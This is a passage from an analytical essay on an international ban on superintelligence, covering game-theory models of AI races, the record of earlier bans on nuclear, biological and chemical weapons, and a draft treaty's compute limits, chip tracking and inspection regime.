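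Individuals can differ greatly from the average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has well under a 1% chance of dying in the next year, while an 85-year-old has a roughly 10% chance. If both care only about their own survival and put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, the 85-year-old should wait a year only if doing so cuts that risk by at least about 8 percentage points. For the 20-year-old, a small fraction of one point would be enough. Most 85-year-olds also care about other things, such as what happens to their grandchildren. And if ordinary medicine could slow ageing, everyone would be less likely to die while waiting.

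The biggest disagreement is over whether people who might live in later centuries count as much as people alive now. If they do, losing all of them would be far worse than a decade's delay, and even a small reduction in risk would justify the wait. In his online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he set aside the question of how to minimise the risk to humanity as a whole, and that other important factors would matter to an overall judgement. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's premises are narrower than this reading suggests, but someone who wants to go faster could easily quote his conclusion without them.

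### Models of a race

A government might think a ban would be good for the world and still not join if it expected others to cheat. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early mathematical model of a race to superintelligence. In the model, each competitor chooses how much care to take over safety, and taking more care slows it down. Competitors therefore skimp on safety, which raises the risk of catastrophe, and they are most tempted to do so when the race is close.

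In one surprising result, a catastrophe becomes more likely when competitors know more about each other's progress. A competitor who knows they are slightly behind can presumably tell how much caution they would have to give up to get ahead. This matters for a ban because inspectors checking a country's compliance might also learn how advanced its research is. It may be safer for them to report only violations.

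Roussel and colleagues built on this work in 2026 to ask when a state would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. Their paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In the model, each of two states either pauses or races. A win by a racing state carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, while a win by a pausing state carries none. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, so if *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which can be larger than the value of winning, a possibility that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had not allowed for.

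If both states do the same thing, the leader's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures uncertainty. A state that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 in capability. Take two equal states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, so each expects 0.5. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to 82% and it expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). That is less than 0.5 once *C* is above about 1.6, so a state that believes its rival will pause should pause too if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

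If the rival races, pausing is much less attractive, because the state that pauses will probably lose and will suffer any catastrophe anyway. With *s* as the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85 here) and *P* as a state's own chance of winning when both do the same, pausing is its best choice if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)(1-P)-1$$

when the rival pauses, and if

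$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{(1-s)/\sigma}-1\right)(1-P)-1$$

when the rival races. For two equal states, these formulas give:

| Assumptions | Lowest *C* at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Lowest *C* at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
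| Loser gets something, low uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race ("Preemption", as Roussel and colleagues call it). Above the higher one, both pause ("Safe Harmony"). In between, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise ("Trust"). A ban is therefore easier to sustain when the loser still benefits from the winner's success, which gives the leading state a reason to promise in advance that it will share.

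Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, "Subversion". Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ = 0.2, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, so that it would win 88% of the time if both did the same. If *C* is 2, the leader does best to pause whatever its rival does. But the follower does best to race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. In a real negotiation, the country that is behind might therefore be the reluctant one, contrary to the assumption that the leader has most to lose from a ban.

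In the model, when both states pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence, and it is perfectly safe. A state that pauses therefore gives up only some chance of being the winner, whereas a country that accepted a ban lasting decades would also give up the benefits of superintelligence during that time. The results therefore support a pause to make AI safe more than they support a permanent prohibition. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it, so σ measures how hard it is to predict the winner.

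The 15% risk figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. A government might estimate the risk quite differently, and a simpler game shows how much that would matter.

### A game with two states

Suppose again that each of two states can stop or race, and score the results out of 100. If both stop, each gets 50. If only one races and there is no catastrophe, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each gets 60. A catastrophe leaves both with 0. Its probability is *q* if one state races and *p* if both do, and *p* is higher because competitors cut corners. So a state that races alone expects 100(1 − *q*), the other expects 20(1 − *q*), and if both race, each expects 60(1 − *p*).

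| Chance of catastrophe | Both stop | It races, rival stops | It stops, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 20%, *p* = 30% | 50 | 80 | 16 | 42 |
| *q* = 60%, *p* = 70% | 50 | 40 | 8 | 18 |
| *q* = 90%, *p* = 97% | 50 | 10 | 2 | 1.8 |

With the lowest risks, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 80 instead of 50 by racing if its rival stops, and 42 instead of 16 if its rival races, so it should race whatever the rival does. Both states therefore race and get 42, although each would have got 50 if both had stopped. People who say that a ban is bound to fail have this situation in mind.

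With the middle risks, racing alone brings only 40, so a state that is sure its rival will stop does better to stop too. But if the rival races, the state does better to race as well, getting 18 instead of 8. Each state should therefore stop if it thinks the other is more likely than not to stop. The obstacle in this case is mistrust, so a treaty could work even without punishments if each side could see that the other was complying.

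With the highest risks, each state should stop, whether or not the other does. But if one state races anyway, the other's expected payoff is only 2 from stopping and 1.8 from racing. Stopping is better only because racing offers almost nothing, and both payoffs are close to that of certain ruin.

In general, stopping is the best reply to a rival that stops if *q* is above 50%, and the best reply to a rival that races if *p* is above (2 + *q*)/3. The first threshold depends on treating a catastrophe as no worse than getting nothing. If extinction is worth −*K* instead of 0, it becomes

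$$q > \frac{50}{100+K}$$

With *K* = 100 the threshold falls from 50% to 25%, and with *K* = 900 it falls to 5%. So a government that thinks catastrophe is unlikely but unimaginably bad has the same reason to keep to a ban as one that thinks it likely. *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) is a more general study, without experiments, of how groups cooperate to avoid a shared loss. It similarly found that high risk makes coordination much more likely, especially in small groups. For now, few states are able to build a superintelligence.

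Inspections can remove the incentive to cheat even if no state changes its mind about the risk. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that cheats gets 80 because the other state keeps its promise throughout. If the other state noticed early enough to start racing too, the cheating state would end up with about 42, which is less than the 50 it would have had by stopping. Each state would then need to trust its own ability to catch up rather than the other's intentions. Inspections work less well if AI does the research, since a few months of undetected work could then create too large a lead.

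Much of the dispute about whether a ban could hold is therefore about what states believe. People who say that no country would ever stop usually assume that governments see the risk as low, while people who say that self-interest would make them stop assume that governments see it as high, or will. The two governments may also disagree, and one that sees the risk as low is enough to restart the race. If one believes the lowest figures in the table and the other believes the middle ones, the first will race. The second will then race too, even though it thinks racing will probably end in disaster, because it expects 18 if it races and 8 if it doesn't.

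Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger. They cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023, President Biden's order on AI safety that year, and the network of national safety institutes that followed. These are weak signs, because governments sacrifice little by signing a declaration or opening an institute. President Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. It would be better evidence if a government gave up something it wanted, such as a large training run, because of the risk.

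### What the models leave out

In both games, each state chooses only once between two options. Real governments could slow down without stopping, and could change course as they learned more. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game a state would pause until further safety work was worth less to it than getting ahead of its rival, so a pause could end well before the technology was safe. They also expect that more competitors would make a moratorium harder to sustain. The danger may continue even after one state wins, because the loser may go on to build its own superintelligence with less care.

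The economist James Miller suggested that a country about to lose the race might think it worth starting a nuclear war to avoid losing. Fear of such an attack could persuade the leading country to accept a ban, but it could equally persuade that country to hide its work. A country that feared attack would also be reluctant to show inspectors where its data centres were.

The people who make a state's decisions may have different interests from the country as a whole. An American president may care more about the next election than about the country's position in ten years, and companies that would lose a great deal from a ban will lobby against it. The models also treat a superintelligence that obeys its holder as a good result for the whole country that built it. If one person or a small group controlled it, most citizens might get far less than the winner's 100, and possibly less than the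 50 they would have had under a ban. A ruler who expected to command the system personally might value winning at 200. With a 60% chance of catastrophe, racing alone would be worth 80 to that ruler, who would break a ban that most of the country had good reason to keep.

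## The record of earlier bans on dangerous technology

Governments have faced the choice in these games with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and scientists have faced a milder form of it with two kinds of genetic research. Some of the bans held fairly well. One proposed ban never took effect, and another remained in force while the Soviet Union secretly violated it.

### The Baruch Plan

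In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the financier Bernard Baruch told a United Nations commission that his country would give them up if the world agreed to a strong enough system of control. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with uranium, and would license and inspect the rest. This would have made inspection simpler, because a dangerous plant run by anyone else would be illegal whatever its stated purpose. Baruch also wanted the authority to do all research on atomic explosives, since inspectors who knew less than the cheats might not recognise what they saw.

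He thought a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. That left little time for debate, so no country would be able to veto a punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bombs first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. On 30 December the commission approved it by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, so the plan went no further.

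Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's files in which he let Molotov propose permanent international inspection, after a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation had warned that the country seemed to oppose any kind of verification. But Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for Stalin, was certain forty years later that Stalin would not have given up on building a bomb, and that he knew Truman wouldn't give up his bombs either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

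The order of the steps was also a problem. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. Roussel and colleagues' model includes a similar case, in which the leader is content to stop but the follower does better by racing. A ban on superintelligence could have the same problem if the leading country kept its best models until everyone else had complied.

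### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Other countries that joined promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and could have civilian nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts material from civilian plants to bombs.

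President Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, feared that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, up from four when he spoke. There were about six in 1970, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb, and seven in 1975, after India's first test. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine today.

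This is encouraging, but we can't credit the treaty with the whole difference. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban and describing what might happen if the talks failed, so he had reason to dwell on the worst case. Countries such as West Germany and Japan could also do without a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991, so the treaty is unlikely to have been its only reason for giving them up.

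India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it by building bombs. Iraq did join, but ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The inspectors learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA later gained the right to inspect more widely in countries that agreed to allow it. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Years of sanctions followed, but SIPRI estimates that North Korea now has about 60 warheads.

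The countries allowed to keep their nuclear weapons have not disarmed. SIPRI estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February, and in May the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. A ban that permanently favours a few countries gives the others less reason to obey as time passes. A treaty that let the countries now leading in AI keep developing it would probably cause similar resentment.

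### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons for everyone, but it had no inspectors. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. He gave up little, because he had nuclear weapons and his advisers doubted that germs would be much use in a war.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, hiding much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug maker. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, on diseases that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed them for years. The West learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik,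 defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, another Biopreparat official who defected, said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If each side will stop only when it trusts the other to stop, a belief like that is enough to keep an arms race going.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much stronger checks. According to If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the convention has 193 parties, and its organisation, the OPCW, inspects members and monitors the destruction of their weapons. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and had destroyed all of them by July 2023. The chemical industry largely accepted inspections because poison gas was not its business and it wanted to keep trading in ordinary chemicals.

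Syria is the clearest case of a country violating the Chemical Weapons Convention after joining it. It joined in 2013 under threat of American attack, after its forces killed hundreds of people with sarin, a nerve gas, and it handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine since joining. The United States responded to chemical attacks with air strikes in 2017 and 2018, but Syria's government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in 2024. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country, but no member did so in at least the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

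The chemical ban had inspectors and did better than the biological one, which fits the view in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that verification is essential. But a laboratory is also easier to hide than a chemical stockpile, and inspectors might well have missed some of Biopreparat's work. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds that even these two bans, among the most successful, failed to restrain rogue regimes and terrorists.

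Verification is also unusual outside nuclear arms control. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), more than a dozen nuclear agreements since the Second World War have required it, but only two major agreements on other weapons have. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the ban on biological weapons, partly because it feared that inspections would put its defence research and its companies' secrets at risk.

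### Why states refuse inspectors

States rarely limit their weapons, even though two rivals that both spent less could be just as secure and much richer. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. They argue that states refuse because inspectors who can detect cheating can often also learn how to attack the country.

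In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Suppose that in each period a secret effort costs *k* and has a chance λ of producing the weapon. Having the weapon is worth *G* more to the cheat than being caught and punished. If the effort fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. *S* is the most that the other state can offer for compliance and take away if it discovers cheating. If we ignore the lower value of later gains, the state has no reason to cheat when

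$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k$$

The left side is the expected loss from exposure, which can happen because monitors notice the effort or because it succeeds and the new weapon becomes known. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. With *G* = 10, *S* = 4 and *k* = 0.4, the required chance of detection rises quickly as cheating gets faster:

| Chance that cheating succeeds in one period (λ) | Chance of detection needed (τ) |
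|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 40% | 83% |

The inspected state can also safely reveal only so much. Beyond that point, the other state would rather use what it has learned to attack or arm than keep the agreement. If one side needs more openness to detect cheating than the other can safely allow, no deal is possible. The model implies that if openness carried no military risk, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

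Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the sites of the security office that protected him. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to investigate it. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam and reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding something, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003.

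States have sometimes avoided the problem by limiting things that outsiders can see. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Governments failed to agree on similar limits for aircraft and armies, partly because an airliner factory could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain also refused inspectors because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. Later, satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missile silos without visiting them, which helped make their 1972 agreement possible.

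Mobile missiles were too easy to hide from satellites, so the United States and the Soviet Union needed inspectors to verify their 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles. Neither country could accept the original American proposal for inspections anywhere at any time. The Americans then devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the legal ones. Soviet leaders also decided that inspections would embarrass their generals more than they would weaken the country.

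The problem is as serious as ever in Iran, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 and again from February 2026. Iran has told the IAEA that it can't discuss resuming inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). An Iranian deputy foreign minister suggested that the agency probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). A government hiding a bomb programme could give the same reasons for refusing. The IAEA doesn't know what has become of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. In November the body that chooses Iran's supreme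 leader asked the authorities to study leaving the treaty, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran : l'Assemblée des experts veut examiner une sortie du TNP* (2026).

Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from a few cases. The arms races in those cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but fear of inspection did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. The ban on biological weapons doesn't fit the theory neatly, since governments signed it without a good way to monitor one another. The United States gave up little by signing because it had little use for the weapons. The Soviet Union then cheated, much as the theory predicts.

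### Two cases of restraint by scientists

Scientists have sometimes paused dangerous research without waiting for governments. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for instance, about putting genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria that can live in people. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Nobody is known to have broken the pause, even though it had no inspectors or legal penalties.

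The pause that the biologists asked for was fairly easy to accept. It lasted about seven months and affected a small community that depended largely on public grants and on one another's good opinion. Hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet. By 1977 companies were interested, and a team in San Francisco racing to copy the insulin gene used genetic material that the American authorities had not yet approved.

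Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. No global treaty bans it, but many countries do, and the organisers of an international summit in 2015 called it irresponsible to proceed until it was safe and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Several foreign scientists had known something of his plans, but none stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

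The norm survived He's breach in that no rush of similar births followed. The norm was a majoritarian strategy in Yudkowsky's sense, because when He broke it, he may have seriously wronged three children but didn't endanger the world.

### Bans on knowledge

The United States has also tried to ban the spread of knowledge. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, unless the government declassifies it. Most secrecy rules bind only people the government has trusted with secrets, but this "born secret" rule also applies to private citizens who have never seen a classified document.

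The main test of the rule came in 1979, when a small magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. In March a federal judge ordered the magazine not to publish. He accepted that the order restricted freedom of the press but thought that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. The magazine appealed. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court has decided whether the rule is constitutional.

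The government failed to keep the idea secret, but no country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of Morland's article. Building one still required plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off. Controls on the materials therefore worked even after the knowledge leaked. Controls on AI chips would be less reliable, since each leaked training method would weaken them a little. A rule against sharing training methods would also stop safety researchers from checking one another's work, and would leave a few officials and companies knowing far more than everyone else.

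### How AI compares

| Case | What it restricted | How visible the activity was | How useful it was to those giving it up | How others checked | Who cheated and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All national bomb programmes | Large plants visible | Very | A world authority, never created | Never in force; Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | New nuclear powers | Fairly | Very, but civilian power stayed legal | IAEA inspections | Iraq and North Korea, among others; war and sanctions |
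| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | Barely | Not very, for the United States | No inspections | Soviet Union; no serious punishment |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Moderately | Not very, for most armies | OPCW inspections | Syria; sanctions and air strikes |
| Asilomar pause, 1974–75 | Some DNA experiments | Barely | Scientifically useful, little profit yet | Other scientists | No known breach |
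| Heritable genome editing | Births from edited embryos | Barely | Not very, so far | National laws and ethics boards | He Jiankui; prison |
| Large AI training runs | Not yet banned | Buildings visible, their use much less so | Extremely | Not yet agreed | Not applicable |

AI development looks easier to detect than work on biological weapons, because satellites can find a data centre large enough for a frontier training run. But satellite images can't easily show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Governments had the same problem with aircraft factories between the wars, and someone probably has to look inside to solve it. *Governing dual-use technologies* suggests that an AI agreement may need access to data centres and even to code.

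Inspecting a data centre could also expose secrets unrelated to compliance, such as customers' data, military work or the methods that give a country its lead. An inspector could memorise a method and take it home, which isn't possible with a centrifuge. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that inspection is safer at private companies with no role in national security. By that reasoning, AI is safer to inspect for now because private companies run most of it, but this advantage will shrink as armies and intelligence agencies come to depend on those companies. A device that confirmed only that no forbidden training was taking place, as the missile sensor did for banned missiles, would help a great deal.

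AI's usefulness is the main reason it would be harder to ban than earlier dangerous technologies. Most countries that gave up germ weapons and poison gas had little use for them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members keep the profitable part of nuclear technology. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* describes broad bans on AI as unlikely to succeed because it has so many uses. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave most of these uses legal, but the limit would be harder to define than a limit on uranium enrichment. The reactor at Bushehr in Iran uses uranium enriched to 4.5%, while weapons need about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. They have no equally good way to measure how close a model is to superintelligence.

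Cheating would be easier to spot if a ban set its limit well below the point of danger. Coe and Vaynman observe that governments between the wars could have made limits on armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic cost would have been absurd. A ban on every large training run would also make cheating easier to spot, at a smaller economic cost. Companies that expect to earn fortunes from larger models would oppose it much harder than chemical companies opposed a ban on poison gas. But governments can overrule their own companies, and there are only a few frontier developers.

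A ban on superintelligence would also have to meet a higher standard than nuclear nonproliferation. Having nine nuclear powers instead of 20 or 25 is a good result, because each additional one adds to the danger. But *If Anyone Builds It* treats even a single superintelligence built outside a treaty as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Anyone who accepts that comparison can't take much comfort from the nuclear record, though it can reasonably reassure people who mainly want to slow the technology down or keep it to a few supervised projects.

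Inspectors and satellites missed major violations of earlier bans. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological programme from a defector, and inspectors found important parts of Iraq's weapons programmes only after Saddam's son-in-law fled the country in a family dispute. Both countries' programmes employed many people, whereas a secret AI project that had automated most of its research would have few people who could expose it.

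## What a ban on AI would prohibit and how it could be checked

Inspectors can enforce a ban only if they know what to look for, and "superintelligence" is too vague for that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes something easier to measure. It contains a full draft treaty, with commentary on each article, that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

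They would prefer to limit AI by what it can do. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the number of operations used in training:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Legal without permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Legal with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Above 10²³, to modify a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

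The upper limit is low enough that nobody could legally repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Between 50 and 100 models were already over the limit in mid-2025. People could keep using them, since developers have published many of them and nobody can recall every copy. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the point where they expect danger, partly because better training methods will make models more capable with the same number of operations. As a result, the agreement would forbid a lot of harmless work.

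A developer who wanted to train a model in the middle range would have to show inspectors all the code and data, and could use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. A French bank that wanted to train its own medium-sized language model would need permission from both governments. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for activities they considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

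### Finding the chips

The agreement would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to keep the chips in a declared facility. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Owners could retain ownership of their chips and use them remotely. Governments would register each cluster's location and contents, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

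Scher and colleagues would look for the largest clusters first. Their deadlines roughly match the time a cluster of each size would need to reach the forbidden total, if it ran at half its theoretical speed:

| Size of cluster (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | When inspectors should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
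| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The draft gives governments inconsistent deadlines for registering every cluster above 16 H100s. One article allows 120 days, while the timetable in an appendix allows two years, which seems more realistic. Intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips from its size, heat and power lines, but Scher and colleagues aren't sure about 1,000 chips, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. To find small clusters, governments would rely more on sales records, informants and undercover police.

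Smuggled chips are a particular problem because their sales records are false or missing. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If the lower figure is right and inspectors find 99% of those chips, 1,000 would remain, enough to reach the forbidden total in 12 days if someone brought them together.

New chips would be easier to track. Nearly all of the most advanced ones come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. The agreement would stop production at any factory they couldn't monitor, and would normally forbid sales to countries that hadn't joined. China is developing its own supply chain, so new chips may become harder to track.

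After finding the chips, inspectors would need to know what the chips were being used for. The agreement allows inference, which means running an already trained model, so ChatGPT could keep answering questions. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could make large-scale training impractical by limiting the speed of those connections. They could also measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If these checks were not convincing enough, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

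All of these checks require people on site, who might learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. Chips that report their own use remotely would reduce that risk, much as the missile sensor did in the 1980s. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reliable versions would take two to five years to develop, so a government that wanted an emergency ban would have to start with the more intrusive on-site checks.

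### Who would inspect and punish

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement. The two could add members and amend the treaty on their own, while other countries could only make suggestions. This may be realistic, since no ban could work without both of them. But it would give two governments control over everyone else's AI, and a similar arrangement in the Non-Proliferation Treaty has caused much resentment.

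The council would also have to agree unanimously to any surprise inspection of a suspicious site. The draft doesn't exclude a member from voting on its own case, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. They would continue to spy on each other, the agreement forbids them to interfere with each other's satellites, and blocking an inspection would arouse suspicion. Still, inspections would be least dependable in the two countries most able to build a superintelligence.

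If the council approved an inspection, the country would have 24 hours to open the site. That's probably too little time to move thousands of chips unnoticed, but enough to send a copy of a model elsewhere.

Punishment would normally start with sanctions. If those failed or there was no time for them, any member could take what the draft calls "protective actions", which include sabotage by hackers and air strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not seize territory or try to change the government. Other members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

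These threats might work against a small country. They would be much less credible against the United States or China, because bombing either country's data centres could start a nuclear war. Between those two, the agreement would depend mainly on each detecting the other's violations soon enough to resume its own AI work.

### How better methods would weaken the limit

An unregistered cluster of the largest permitted size can do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second. At that rate it would need 731 days to reach 10²⁴. But if training methods improve, developers will need fewer operations to produce an equally capable model. If the number needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *y* years the time in seconds is

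$$t = \frac{10^{24}}{1.58\times 10^{16}\times g^{y}}$$

Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of about 3 times a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that range from 3 to 60. After three years, this gives:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Total gain | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10²⁴ | 731 days | 32 years |
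| 3 times | 27 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 14 months |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 10²¹ | 18 hours | 12 days |
| 60 times | 216,000 | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5 minutes | 78 minutes |

If training efficiency improved tenfold each year, the training run would be legal because it would use fewer than the 10²² operations that require approval. If efficiency improved threefold each year, the run would become legal after a little over four years. To keep the original two-year delay after three years of improvement at the slower rate, governments would have to lower the limit on unregistered clusters from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one. At the faster rate, the limit would have to be about a sixtieth of an H100, roughly the power of a games console.

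This doesn't mean someone with 16 chips could build a superintelligence in three years. Models trained with 10²⁴ operations were not catastrophically dangerous in 2025, and a superintelligence might need far more. If training a dangerous model took 10²⁶ operations today, the same cluster would need 200 years now, 7 years if algorithms became 27 times more efficient, and 73 days if they became 1,000 times more efficient. A ban would probably also slow this progress, since researchers couldn't test ideas in large training runs.

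The limit on modifying existing models is weak even without better methods. The owner of an unregistered cluster could break it in 73 days by running 10²³ operations on a model published before the agreement. Such models may be much more capable than anything people could legally train from scratch.

### The ban on research

Better methods would weaken any fixed limit, so the agreement also restricts research. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for splitting training across many small sites, and improvements to AI chips or how they are made. Research on a specific use, such as diagnosing a disease or predicting the climate, stays legal if it doesn't bring general AI closer to superintelligence.

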